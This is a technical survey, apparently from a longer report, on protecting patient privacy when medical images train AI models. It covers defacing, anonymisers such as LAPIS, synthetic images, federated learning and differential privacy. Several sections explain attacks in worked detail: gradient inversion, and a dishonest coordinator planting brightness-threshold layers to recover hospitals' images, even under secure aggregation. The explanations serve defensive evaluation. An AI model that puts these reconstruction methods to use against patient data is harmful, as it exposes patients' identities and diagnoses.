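Some tools deal with burned-in text by rejecting files that may contain it. *QICOM* (2026), an open-source program for comparing image quality, cleans headers but can't detect text in pixels. It generally rejects a DICOM image unless the header marks it as free of burned-in text. This is a sensible precaution, but equipment doesn't always fill in that header field. QICOM also leaves file names unchanged, so a file named after the patient would still identify her.

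To detect the text, software finds the areas that contain writing, reads the writing, and decides whether it identifies the patient. *Exploring AI-Based System Design for Pixel-Level Protected Health Information Detection* (Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues, 2025) tested several combinations of tools on 1,000 scans with invented text added. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, found 30% of the identifying items. The best combination used separate models to find and read the text and the language model GPT-4o to judge it. It found 98% of the items but missed about 30.

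On 550 more realistic images based on the MIDI-B data, the same system found 96% of the identifying items but also flagged many harmless ones. When the researchers told GPT-4o not to count study and image numbers as identifying, it found 98% of the remaining items with far fewer false alarms. But that instruction leaves in place numbers that someone could use to match a patient's entries across two datasets.

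GPT-4o is an old model now, and newer ones probably read and judge text better. A hospital that uses a cloud model to find identifying text has to send that text to the provider, so it needs an agreement with the provider. Otherwise, it needs to run a model on its own computers, as the Moffitt cancer centre in Florida does with its AI tools, according to Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*.

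Once software has found the text in an image, it can cover it with a black box or fill the area with plausible anatomy. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) and *Masking Is Not Enough* (2026) both describe systems that fill the area. A filled image looks more natural, and a model can't learn to associate black boxes with a particular hospital or disease. But the new pixels are a guess, so a small nodule in the filled area could disappear. Filling also doesn't remove text that the software missed. The system in *Masking Is Not Enough* masks only what it has recognised, so the researchers had to check the finished images for leftover identifiers.

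### Removing the face

A head scan records the skin as well as the brain, and ordinary software can turn it into a three-dimensional picture of the patient's face. *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which free face recognition software identified half of the participants from such pictures in under ten minutes.

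Wang and colleagues compared four defacing tools on scans from 88 brain patients and 97 patients with head and neck cancer. They made a picture of each face before and after defacing and measured how well a face recognition network could match the two. The volume changes in the table are averages for the brain patients.

| Tool | Method | AUC across types of scan | Largest change in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
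| Quickshear | Cuts off the face along a plane | 0.61–0.74 | Mouth cavity, 86.6% |
| Carina's deidentifier | Blurs the face | 0.59–0.80 | None measurable |
| Mri_reface | Substitutes an average face | 0.70–0.91 | Lens of the eye, 9.2% |
| Biometric_mask | Removes part of the face | 0.76–0.94 | Mouth cavity, 68.2% |

On brain MRI, the AUC ranged from 0.59 with Carina's tool to 0.94 with biometric_mask. Two hospitals that both deface their scans could therefore give patients very different protection. biometric_mask left the most recognisable faces even though it destroyed much of the mouth, so removing more tissue didn't guarantee more privacy. Carina's tool preserved every organ's volume but raised the typical CT brightness of the eyes by 44% in the brain patients, which could mislead a model used to analyse eyes.

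These figures exclude scans on which the tools failed, and only 48 of the 88 brain patients had complete MRI scans. The researchers had no photographs of the patients, so they compared each defaced scan with the original. An attacker with a photograph from social media might do worse, and the AUCs are more useful for ranking the tools than for estimating a patient's risk.

Other files can also reveal the face. Radiotherapy departments store maps of the radiation dose, which often follow the outline of the head. The network could match a brain patient's unaltered dose map to the original CT scan with an AUC of 0.86. Defacing only the CT would therefore leave part of the face in the dose map.

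Hiding part of a face in an ordinary photograph is weaker still. Cho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How much of a face is a face*, masked artificial portraits and had an image generator fill the gaps. When they covered only the eyes, as medical journals traditionally do, software matched 98.87% of the filled faces to the originals. Covering the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth reduced this to 33.93%. The test used the same picture before and after masking, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could match a different photograph of the same person. But someone who covers only her eyes before sending a chatbot a picture of a rash on her cheek does very little to hide her identity.

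Defacing protects against face recognition and nothing else. Heinrich's software could still match a defaced head scan from its internal anatomy.

### Bending a chest radiograph

A chest radiograph has no face to cut away, and the ribs that identify the woman lie over the lungs that the model needs to see. PriCheXy-Net, the first trained anonymiser for these images, bends the anatomy slightly instead of deleting any of it. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning-based Anonymization of Chest Radiographs*, combined three networks:

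1. A generator takes a radiograph and calculates how far to move each point. The program limits and smooths these movements so that the result still looks like a chest.
2. The group's earlier verification network scores how well the bent radiograph matches another image.
3. A classifier looks for 14 findings, such as pneumonia and emphysema, in the bent radiograph.
4. Training adjusts the generator to lower the verification score while keeping the classifier accurate. It also keeps updating the other two networks, so the generator can't succeed merely by exploiting a fixed weakness in them.

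The group then retrained the verification network on bent images and used it to compare bent images with real ones. The table shows how the results on ChestX-ray14 changed as the group allowed more bending.

| Maximum bending | Re-identification AUC | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.805 |
| 0.001 | 0.747 | 0.804 |
| 0.005 | 0.643 | 0.793 |
| 0.01 | 0.577 | 0.762 |

The first step barely reduces diagnostic performance, while the last reduces it much more for a similar gain in privacy. Cruder methods, such as pixelating the images and adding random noise, lowered the re-identification score to about 0.5, but they also lowered the diagnostic score to between 0.50 and 0.53, leaving the images useless for either purpose.

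### Replacing the part that identifies her

LAPIS changes a numerical description of the image instead of moving its parts. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026), in *LAPIS*, start with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns an image into a code and a decoder turns the code back into an image. The code is a grid of 32 by 32 positions with 128 numbers at each. The software splits the numbers at every position into an identity part and a clinical part:

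identity part: a = Uᵀz

clinical part: c = z − Ua

Here z is the list of 128 numbers, and U is a set of eight directions that the software learns during training. Suppose z had only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the identity direction lay along the first. The identity part would be 3 and the clinical part would be (0, 4).

To anonymise the image, the software chooses two other patients, or donors, with broadly similar findings and scan settings, and mixes their identity parts in random proportions. If the donors' identity parts were 1 and 2, mixed equally, the new code would be (1.5, 4). The decoder turns this code into the image that the hospital releases. Using two donors avoids giving the woman's radiograph the identity of one other real patient, and the software rejects any mixture that still resembles her or either donor too closely.

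Identity and disease are not guaranteed to separate in this way, so the software has to be trained to separate them. Training rewards it when the identity part distinguishes patients, penalises it when a network can recognise patients from the clinical part, and checks that the clinical part still predicts the 14 findings. During training, the software also swaps identity parts between patients and is penalised if the decoded image looks unrealistic, loses findings or still matches its source. When Paul and colleagues trained the software without these swaps, both privacy and diagnosis became much worse.

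They assumed an attacker who knows the anonymisation method and can train on its output. For each anonymiser, they trained three kinds of network on pairs of images (two originals, two anonymised images, or one of each) and reported the most successful. The cross-study column shows how well an attacker can link an anonymised image to a different radiograph of the same patient, and the same-image column shows how well an attacker can link it to its own original. The next column shows how often a simple search for similar-looking images, without any training, ranked the original first. To measure diagnostic performance, they trained a classifier on the released images and tested it on real ones.

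| Images released | Cross-study AUC | Same-image AUC | Original ranked first | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.974 | 0.999 | 100% | 0.812 |
| Autoencoder only | 0.961 | 0.983 | 94.3% | 0.798 |
| Noise added to the code | 0.897 | 0.912 | 71.8% | 0.741 |
| PriCheXy-Net | 0.826 | 0.784 | 22.4% | 0.768 |
| LAPIS | 0.791 | 0.868 | 34.7% | 0.786 |

LAPIS did best against cross-study links, but its score of 0.791 is still well above 0.5, the level of chance. If an attacker with the woman's June radiograph searched for her January one among 1,000 strangers' images, about 210 of those would rank above hers on average, compared with 26 if the hospital had released the originals. That would frustrate a search with no other clues. But if the attacker had a list of 20 candidates of the right age from the right hospital, only about four strangers would rank above her, so the match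 would still be useful evidence.

PriCheXy-Net did better than LAPIS against an attacker who already has the original radiograph and wants to find its anonymised copy, perhaps to read the diagnosis attached to it. LAPIS changes the image's appearance but mostly leaves the ribs where they were, while PriCheXy-Net moves them. A hospital would therefore have to decide which kind of attacker it is more worried about. For patients who return often, the greater danger is probably that someone links their separate studies. These patients are also sicker. In ChestX-ray14, 50.0% of images from patients with repeat studies show a finding, compared with 26.7% from patients with only one study.

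LAPIS lowered the average diagnostic AUC by 0.026, of which 0.014 came from the autoencoder alone and 0.012 from replacing the identity part. The loss was larger, at 0.034, for emphysema, which damages the lung's air sacs and shows up as a faint, diffuse change in texture. Replacing the identity part changes brightness gradually across the image, and Paul and colleagues suspect that this interferes with the texture change. The loss for hernia was 0.043, but only 28 test patients had one, so it could be chance.

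The separation is also imperfect. A network could still recognise patients from the clinical part with an AUC of 0.712, and predict disease from the identity part with an AUC of 0.661. Some features that make a chest recognisable are apparently also signs of illness, so no split of the code could completely separate identity from disease.

### Why one anonymiser has two scores

PriCheXy-Net's re-identification AUC was 0.577 in the original 2022 test and 0.826 in a 2026 test by Paul and colleagues. They say the results differ because they measured links between separate studies, while the original test measured links between an image and its source. That explanation doesn't fit the original paper, because Packhäuser and colleagues also compared each deformed image with a different image of the same patient.

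The attackers' skill is a better explanation. The 2022 network was trained on 10,000 pairs and scored only 0.818 on unaltered images. The same group had already shown that such a network could reach 0.994 with about 800,000 pairs. For the attack, the group retrained the 2022 network only on bent images, although it then had to compare bent images with real ones. The 2026 networks were trained on that comparison, with pairs drawn from about 60,000 images, and scored 0.974 on unaltered images. The 0.577 therefore measures PriCheXy-Net's protection against a fairly weak attacker.

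An anonymiser can appear to work just because the attacking network has not been trained on images like its output. The autoencoder row in the table checks for this. The autoencoder changes images slightly but is not designed to remove identity, and an attacker trained on its output was hardly affected. Anyone assessing an anonymiser should ask for an adaptive test like this, and for the attacker's score on unaltered images.

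### Choosing how much to remove

*Semantics versus Identity* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets a hospital set the level of privacy. The software uses a re-identification network to find the regions of an image that most resemble the patient's overall identity embedding, and blanks out as many as the hospital chooses. A medical foundation model describes the original image, and another network removes the identifying part of that description. A diffusion model then redraws the image from the unblanked regions and what remains of the description.

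At a setting where the attacker's first choice was right 10% of the time, diagnostic AUC fell only from 0.872 to 0.861 on CheXpert, but from 0.848 to 0.737 on ChestX-ray14. Outlining structures in the image suffered most, with the overlap between the software's outlines and the correct ones falling from 52.9 to 28.0 on a 100-point scale. It can still be possible to make the right diagnosis from an image that has lost the exact edge of the disease, but a developer training a model to measure tumours would have little use for these images.

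The attacking network had a different design from the one used to build the anonymiser, which makes the test harder to pass. But the researchers don't report training the attacking network on anonymised images, so the 10% may be too optimistic for the same reason as PriCheXy-Net's 0.577. They also estimate that about 44% of the information in the foundation model's description of a radiograph relates to identity. If that is roughly right, strong anonymisation will always remove much of the information in that description.

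Tian and colleagues insist that doctors should base clinical decisions on the original images. A continual system could follow this advice by analysing the woman's original radiograph and training on an altered copy. The LAPIS diagnostic test imitated this arrangement. Packhäuser and colleagues instead ran an existing classifier on altered images, which gives weaker evidence about whether a new model can learn from them.

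### Training on artificial images

A hospital could go further and share only artificial images. Image generators can copy their training scans, so the hospital would need a way to reject the copies. A fixed limit on similarity has a weakness because it doesn't account for how many real eyes an artificial eye resembles. An artificial eye might reveal a person if it looks like theirs alone, but not if it looks like hundreds of people's.

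In *Ensuring data protection for eye images by combining fine-tuned image synthesis*, Uschmann, Spreckelsen and Festag (2026) propose a relative test called the Cone of Privacy. The software finds the real image closest to the artificial one and measures the distance between their embeddings. The artificial image passes only if at least 60 real images lie within 1.17 times that distance. If the closest real image were 0.20 away, for example, at least 60 would have to lie within 0.234. The reference collection held two photographs per person, one of each eye, so these 60 images would come from at least 30 people.

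The group adapted a general image generator to 2,000 photographs of university students' eyes and produced 2,000 artificial images. The test rejected 1,348 and passed 652. The rejected images, which the hospital would have to discard, generally looked more like the real collection. They scored 51.3 on a standard measure of difference from it, compared with 82.6 for those that passed.

The test detected more than 97% of real photographs that the group had rotated, flipped or cropped. But it uses a general vision model that responds mainly to large patterns and pose, so it might miss a generated eye image that reproduces a real person's iris in a different position. The method gives no formal guarantee, and the generator has to stay inside the hospital because its parameters may contain memorised originals.

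The relative test could be a particular problem for a model that needs to learn new diseases. An accurate artificial image of a rare condition would resemble one or two real patients and few others, so the test would reject it. The images that passed would mostly show common conditions, which the model probably recognises already.

### When new images arrive every day

Speed is not the main obstacle to anonymising a constant supply of images. *The deployment of ProKnow for cloud-based clinical research in radiotherapy* describes a workflow in development at LMU University Hospital in Germany. A script detects each new file, sends it to a trusted third party for cleaning and retrieves the result within two to three minutes. Tian and colleagues' software redraws an image in about half a second.

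It is harder to keep what the model needs to learn. An anonymiser like LAPIS learns to treat features that stay the same between a patient's visits but differ from other patients as identity, so it can mistake a chronic disease or an implant for identity. Paul and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing patients with the same findings during training, but this works only for findings that somebody has labelled. An anonymiser trained before 2020 might have blurred or replaced the new heart recorders that the Mayo Clinic group taught its model to recognise, leaving the group without examples to train on. A developer could check for this inside the hospital by training one model on the original images and another on altered copies, then comparing how well they recognise each new condition.

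The anonymiser also has to withstand attackers whose methods improve over time. A hospital can anonymise its own copies again with better software, but it can't recall images it has already released or remove their influence from a model that a company has trained on them.

Removing every identifier from a file does not stop a model from memorising the image, so someone with a named copy of the January radiograph could still use a membership test to check whether the model was trained on it.

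Altering the anatomy might make a membership test harder, because the model would not have trained on the exact image the attacker holds. But PriCheXy-Net bends a given radiograph the same way each time, so an attacker with the software could bend their copy too and test that. LAPIS's random mixtures would be harder to reproduce. Neither group ran a membership test on a model trained with its altered images, or checked whether the woman's healthy January radiograph would still bias such a model when she came back in June.

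## Federated learning, which trains without moving the images

A hospital that doesn't want to release even altered images can use federated learning, in which it keeps its images and sends only model updates to a coordinator. The coordinator may be another hospital, an AI company or a research group. Nearly all the evidence on attacks comes from simulations, in which researchers split a research dataset among imaginary hospitals.

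### One round of training

1. The coordinator sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own images, often for one pass through them.
3. Each hospital returns its new parameters, or the difference between these and the ones it received. Either version is called an update.
4. The coordinator averages the updates into a new model and starts the next round.

The usual method, federated averaging, gives more weight to hospitals with more images:

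w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k stands for the parameters that hospital k returns, n_k for its number of training images, and n for the total across all hospitals. Suppose three hospitals train on 500, 300 and 200 images, and their values for one parameter are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, respectively. The parameter's new value is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.47.

Federated learning removes the need for a central store of images. I-MED would not have had to hand its patients' scans to Annalise.ai, and a thief who broke into the developer's servers would not have found them. The January radiograph stays in the hospital's archive, where someone can still steal it. However, the coordinator receives updates calculated from it, and every hospital receives a model trained on it.

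### How an update can contain an image

The simplest case is a fully connected layer, in which each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a bias. If a pixel is twice as bright, a small change to its weight has twice the effect on the output, while a small change to the bias has the same effect whatever the image shows. The gradient for each weight is therefore the gradient for the bias multiplied by the pixel's brightness, so anyone who has both gradients can divide the first by the second to get the brightness.

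If a two-pixel image produces weight gradients of 0.6 and 1.0 and a bias gradient of 0.2, dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the pixels exactly, as 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and 1.0 / 0.2 = 5.

Now add a second image, with pixels 1 and 2 and a bias gradient of 0.6. Its weight gradients are 0.6 and 1.2. The hospital sends the combined gradients, which are 1.2 and 2.2 for the weights and 0.8 for the bias. Division now gives 1.5 and 2.75, a blend that matches neither image. (Averaging instead of adding halves all three numbers and gives the same blend.)

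Training for several steps obscures the images further. Each step changes the parameters, so the next gradient comes from a slightly different model, and the coordinator receives only the total change. Most image models also don't start with a fully connected layer. If that layer comes at the end, division recovers the image's embedding instead of its pixels.

Attackers try to get around these obstacles by trial and error, which researchers call gradient inversion:

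1. The attacker starts with a guess, such as random noise or an average chest radiograph.
2. The attacker calculates the update that the guessed image would have produced.
3. The attacker compares this with the hospital's real update.
4. A program adjusts the guess to reduce the difference, and repeats this thousands of times.

If the hospital trained on several images, the program has to guess all of them together. A large model helps the attacker because each of its many units blends the images in its own proportions. But quite different sets of images can produce nearly the same update.

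### What a coordinator can recover by following the rules

Many studies assume an "honest but curious" coordinator, which runs the training correctly but analyses everything it receives. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) tested this threat on medical images in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* They simulated nine hospitals that trained a model to detect Covid-19 on chest radiographs over 100 rounds. Eight hospitals had between 8 and 512 training images and used batches of four or eight. The ninth had one image, so its update came from one training step on one patient's image.

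The attacker had the model from the start of the round and the hospital's update, including the averages the model uses to normalise its calculations. The attacker also had an average of other chest radiographs to start from. The attack produced a recognisable copy only for the ninth hospital. For the others, including those with just eight images, the results resembled the real images less than the starting image did.

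That comparison matters because chest radiographs all look alike. On SSIM, a similarity scale on which identical images score 1, the average chest scored 0.37 against the ninth hospital's image. A reconstruction could score about 0.5 and still show nothing recognisable. A convincing picture of a chest is therefore weak evidence of a leak unless it is closer to the patient's image than to other people's.

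Newer studies mostly find that these attacks are fragile. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested a batch of one photograph and a single training step, and gave the attacker the correct label. Only one of five modern image models leaked a partly recognisable picture, with a structural similarity (SSIM) to the original of 0.387. Adding a second photograph to the batch lowered the score to 0.108 and reduced the picture to almost pure noise.

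They had also strengthened the attack, so its failure is stronger evidence. Many models keep a running average of their internal values, in which the latest batch typically counts for a tenth. If one such average was 2.0 before a training step and 2.1 after it, the batch's own value was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0. The attacker can use this exact value to check each guess. This check improved reconstructions from an older model, but the attack still failed on another version of that model with the same parts in a different order.

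These results don't show that medical models are safe. Valadi and colleagues used everyday photographs, with one target image per setting, and they warn that common medical designs, such as small networks with low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that an undefended chest X-ray classifier with 91.19% accuracy was prone to reconstruction. Commercial interests may also matter, because Hatamizadeh's group works for NVIDIA and several of Valadi's group work for Scaleout Systems, and both companies make software for federated learning. Both groups have published their code, so others can check the results.

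Attackers can also use outside knowledge of what images usually look like, which Valadi and colleagues excluded. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) describes an attack that gets this knowledge from an image generator. The attack reached an SSIM of 0.444 on small photographs, and the researchers describe it as robust under realistic conditions. Such knowledge may be especially useful in medicine, because an attacker can download thousands of public chest radiographs.

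Another recent attack targets low-rank adaptation, a popular way to adapt foundation models by training a small set of extra parameters instead of the whole model. With batches of four non-medical images, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) raised the SSIM of an existing attack from 0.126 to 0.628. The improvement was smaller with batches of 16 and 32.

Studies disagree about whether attacks recover less as a model's training progresses. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that attacks worked less well on better-trained models, and that doubling the resolution hindered them more than doubling the batch size. But Hatamizadeh and colleagues reconstructed more realistic pictures in later rounds. For hospitals with several images, these pictures matched no training image and so were not a serious leak, but for the hospital with one image, updates from a trained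 model tended to reveal more. The two studies used different attacks, which may explain the disagreement, but a company that keeps updating a well-trained model can't assume that the model's earlier training protects patients.

How often a hospital sends updates probably matters more. On this evidence, a hospital that trains on several hundred radiographs a month is fairly safe from an honest coordinator. If it sent an update after every correction by a radiologist, it would be in nearly the same position as the ninth hospital. Waiting for more cases before each update would help, and so would a replay buffer, because the old images in each batch help to hide the new one.

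An update may reveal information about patients even if nobody can reconstruct an image from it. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* examines a model that turns MRI scans into artificial CT scans. One attack in the paper uses the hospitals' gradients to test whether a particular patient's pair of scans was in the training data.

### A coordinator that tampers with the model

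A dishonest coordinator can change the model before sending it out, so that the updates separate the images instead of blending them. It does this by adding a fully connected layer at the front, in which each unit responds only to images above a certain brightness.

In the earlier example, the image with pixels 3 and 5 has an average brightness of 4, and the one with pixels 1 and 2 has an average of 1.5. Suppose one unit responds to images brighter than 1, and another to images brighter than 3. The gradients are:

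| Unit | Images it responds to | Weight gradients | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter than 1 | Both | 1.2 and 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Brighter than 3 | Only the brighter one | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Difference | Only the darker one | 0.6 and 1.2 | 0.6 |

Dividing the second row gives 3 and 5, and dividing the last row gives 1 and 2. The coordinator has recovered both images exactly. With a thousand units, it can separate hundreds of images, as long as few of them fall between the same two thresholds.

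Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Aegis*, tested this attack on small medical images in a simulation with 100 hospitals. Each hospital trained in batches of 64 for three passes through its data. The attack recovered 89% of chest radiographs, 83% of abdominal CT images and 78% of colon tissue images. In a separate test, changing the batch size from 32 to 128 or the number of passes from one to five barely affected the quality of the copies, so these precautions, which work against an honest coordinator, don't work here.

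Federated learning can leak text as well as images. Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026) simulated six hospitals training a small language model on radiology reports and discharge summaries in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*. A dishonest coordinator recovered between 31% and 44% of sentences exactly. In one set of discharge summaries, increasing the batch from 64 to 256 short passages reduced the rate only from 42.1% to 37.3%. The researchers switched off every defence and describe the figures as an upper limit.

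How much this matters depends on whether hospitals would notice the tampering. Zhang and colleagues assume that a hospital can't reliably tell a tampered model from a normal one. Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that these attacks are limited in practice and that basic monitoring can often detect them. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) tested newer, supposedly stealthier attacks and found that hospitals could still detect them from improbable patterns in the weights or unusual behaviour during training.

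The sceptics seem to be right that tampering leaves traces. In the experiment on radiology reports, the extra layer made the model 1.4% larger, so a hospital that compared it with a published description would have noticed. But Parampottupadam and colleagues write that current federated software doesn't require this comparison. A hospital's monitoring software might also come from the coordinator itself. With continual learning, the model may change legitimately, for example to recognise a new implant, so the hospital would need a trustworthy description of every version.

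Hospitals can also defend themselves without detecting an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' method, each hospital trains on 2,048 artificial images as well as its real ones, so that several images fall between each pair of thresholds and blend together. This cut the share of recovered images to 9–12% and changed diagnostic accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. A coordinator could respond with a larger layer, and the hospital would need more artificial images.

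### Adding up updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single hospital's. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A and B agree on 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 7:

| Hospital | Real change to one parameter | Secret numbers | What it sends |
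|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | +5, +2 | 7.3 |
| B | 0.1 | −5, +7 | 2.1 |
| C | −0.2 | −2, −7 | −9.2 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the coordinator gets the correct total. For a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its change by its weight before adding the secret numbers.

This prevents an honest coordinator from attacking one hospital's update separately, so it could attack only the sum of all the hospitals' updates. The protection is weaker if few hospitals take part, or if only one has much new data that month, because one hospital then contributes much of the sum.

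A dishonest coordinator can create that situation deliberately. *MedLeak* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by a group that overlaps with the one behind *Aegis*, describes such an attack. The coordinator sends one hospital the layer with useful brightness thresholds and sends the others a version with thresholds that none of their images can reach. The other hospitals' changes to that layer are zero, so the sum contains only the target hospital's changes.

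They simulated five hospitals with secure aggregation switched on. The attack recovered 95% of the target hospital's chest radiographs when the hospital had 100, and 81% when it had 500. It took less than ten seconds, and the copies counted as successes had an average SSIM of 0.99. The radiographs were 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for medical models. The coordinator set its thresholds using other images from the same dataset, so the attack might do less well with a public collection that matched the hospital's patients less closely. Hospitals could catch this particular attack by checking that they had all received the same model.

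Secure aggregation does not protect the finished model, because it leaves the sum of the updates unchanged. A model that would have memorised the January radiograph will still do so just as strongly, so membership tests and memorisation bias remain possible.

Federated learning can make it easier to compare versions of a model, because every hospital normally receives a new one in each round. After 100 rounds, a curious employee at one hospital could have 100 versions. If only two hospitals of equal size take part, each can calculate the other's update. For example, if hospital A returned 0.40 for a parameter and the new average is 0.45, hospital B must have returned 0.50.

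### A federated model that keeps learning

Most federated studies use a fixed dataset. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) instead tests a model that learns new findings over time. It divides the CheXpert radiographs among four simulated hospitals. The model first learns six findings, then pneumonia and collapsed areas of lung, and finally two more. At each stage, the hospitals can train only on their recent images.

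Their method, DP-FedEPC, has three components. One is a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for earlier findings:

penalty = λ × Σ F_i × (w_i − w_i*)²

w_i is a parameter's current value, w_i* is its value after the previous stage, F_i estimates how much the parameter mattered, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, moving a parameter by 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.0 when F_i is 4, but only 0.025 when F_i is 0.1.

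The second component replaces the replay buffer of images with up to 20 embeddings per finding, which each hospital stores along with the outputs the model gave for them. Later training penalises changes to those outputs. The third component is differential privacy, which here means capping each radiograph's gradient and adding random noise.

In the table, forgetting is the average drop in a model's AUC on the findings from the first two stages, from its best value to its final value.

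| Method | AUC on all findings | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, newest images only | 0.804 | 0.097 |
| Each hospital alone, with penalty and embeddings | 0.831 | 0.049 |
| Federated, penalty only | 0.850 | 0.038 |
| Federated, embeddings only | 0.843 | 0.041 |
| Federated, penalty and embeddings | 0.862 | 0.020 |
| DP-FedEPC, moderate noise | 0.859 | 0.022 |
| DP-FedEPC, stronger noise | 0.846 | 0.030 |
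| Federated, with all the old images | 0.868 | 0.012 |

The paper's summary reports a gain of 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points over ordinary federated averaging and simple retraining on new images, and a cut in forgetting of more than 40%. The paper's tables don't support the reported gain. With moderate noise, DP-FedEPC scores 5.5 points higher than retraining on the newest images, but 0.9 points lower than ordinary federated averaging that also uses all the old images. It beats hospitals working alone by 2.8 points, and no comparison in the tables gives 4.1. DP-FedEPC cut forgetting by 42% compared with the penalty alone, and by 77% compared with retraining on the newest images.

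The accuracy results are still encouraging. Moderate noise lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, and on radiographs from another hospital the method had an AUC of 0.820, against 0.784 for simple retraining. But Sinhal and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The evidence on privacy is much weaker. The study reports the privacy budget, epsilon, only as roughly in the single digits, with delta at 0.00001, and doesn't give separate figures for the two noise levels. The guarantee covers single radiographs, so it is weaker for a woman who returns for several. The study included no attacks, so it can't show how much harder reconstruction or membership inference would become.

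The embeddings a hospital stores are another risk. Sinhal and colleagues add noise to the summaries that leave the hospital but not to these embeddings, which they accept may leak information. Some embeddings could come directly from one patient's image, and the brain MRI experiments showed that an embedding can be enough to link two scans. A hospital should therefore protect stored embeddings as it would protect images.

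### What happened when hospitals tried it

Hospitals have already used federated learning across countries and continents, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues cite several projects in which it improved medical imaging models. The breathing-tube study was similar, but passed one model from hospital to hospital instead of averaging updates. No attack on a working hospital federation is publicly known. This is only mildly reassuring, because hospitals would not notice a coordinator that analysed their updates without tampering.

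The possibility of an attack affected a real project in Sweden. Two health care providers used federated learning on tables of data, not images, to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator, IMY, reviewed the pilot and concluded that the parameters each provider shared might contain sensitive information. It considered an attack difficult, but thought that one provider might be able to reconstruct the other's private data. The providers did not extend the project, according to Valadi and colleagues.

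Valadi and colleagues present the case as a warning about abandoning useful projects before anyone has measured the risk. The warning is reasonable, but their experiments can't show whether IMY was too cautious, because they tested image models, not models trained on tables. The federation also had only two members, so averaging would have given each very little protection from the other. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning. Valadi and colleagues cite a 2026 government inquiry as part of a shift towards treating it as a responsible way to share data, provided that each project assesses its risks.

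## Differential privacy, which limits what a model learns from one patient

A model can memorise the January radiograph even if the file has no name and never leaves the hospital. Differential privacy limits memorisation directly, by adding enough randomness to training that one record can hardly change the result. Moritz Knolle told Physics World that hospitals have not widely adopted it. The evidence therefore comes from laboratories. Researchers have measured how much accuracy medical models lose when trained this way, but most of the work on continual learning relies on mathematical proofs and everyday photographs.

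### The definition

Suppose a company could train its model twice, once on a dataset D that includes the January radiograph and once on D′, the same dataset without it. Training involves random choices, so either run could produce many different models. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

and if the same is true with D and D′ swapped. Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε), often called the privacy budget, sets how far the two probabilities can differ, and a smaller value protects patients better. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit. Knolle and colleagues set it to one divided by the number of training records.

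S could be the set of models that would miss the woman's pneumonia in June. Suppose training without her January image produces such a model 10% of the time. If epsilon is 0.1 and delta is negligible, training with the image can raise that chance to 11% at most. If epsilon is 1, the limit is 27%.

The limit holds even for an attacker who has the model's parameters, every other training image and unlimited computing power. If epsilon and delta were both zero, no record could affect the model, so it would learn nothing from any patient.

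### Clipping, noise and counting

The usual training method is DP-SGD, which *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) summarises. It changes ordinary training by limiting the size of each image's gradient, adding noise, and tracking the privacy loss.

1. The program picks a random batch of images and calculates a separate gradient for each one.
2. It shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, C. If C is 1, for example, a gradient of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
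3. It adds up the shortened gradients and adds random noise to the total for every parameter. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C.
4. It divides by the batch size and adjusts the parameters.
5. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, tracks how much of the budget all the steps so far have used.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 images, and C and σ are both 1. One image can move the total by at most 1, and the noise in any one direction is typically about as large, so it hides that image's effect. If 500 images push the model in the same direction, they can move the total by up to 500, and the noise hardly matters. If only three patients have a new type of heart recorder, their images can move the total by at most 3. The model therefore has more difficulty learning rare patterns than common ones.

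The total noise also grows with the number of parameters, because each one receives its own noise. In a model with 49.5 million parameters, the noise in this example would have a combined length of about 7,000, while the length of the images' combined contribution could not exceed 1,000. Training only a small part of the model reduces the total noise.

### The limit on membership tests

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that the developer trained on a certain record. If the developer did, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If not, it is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

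true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

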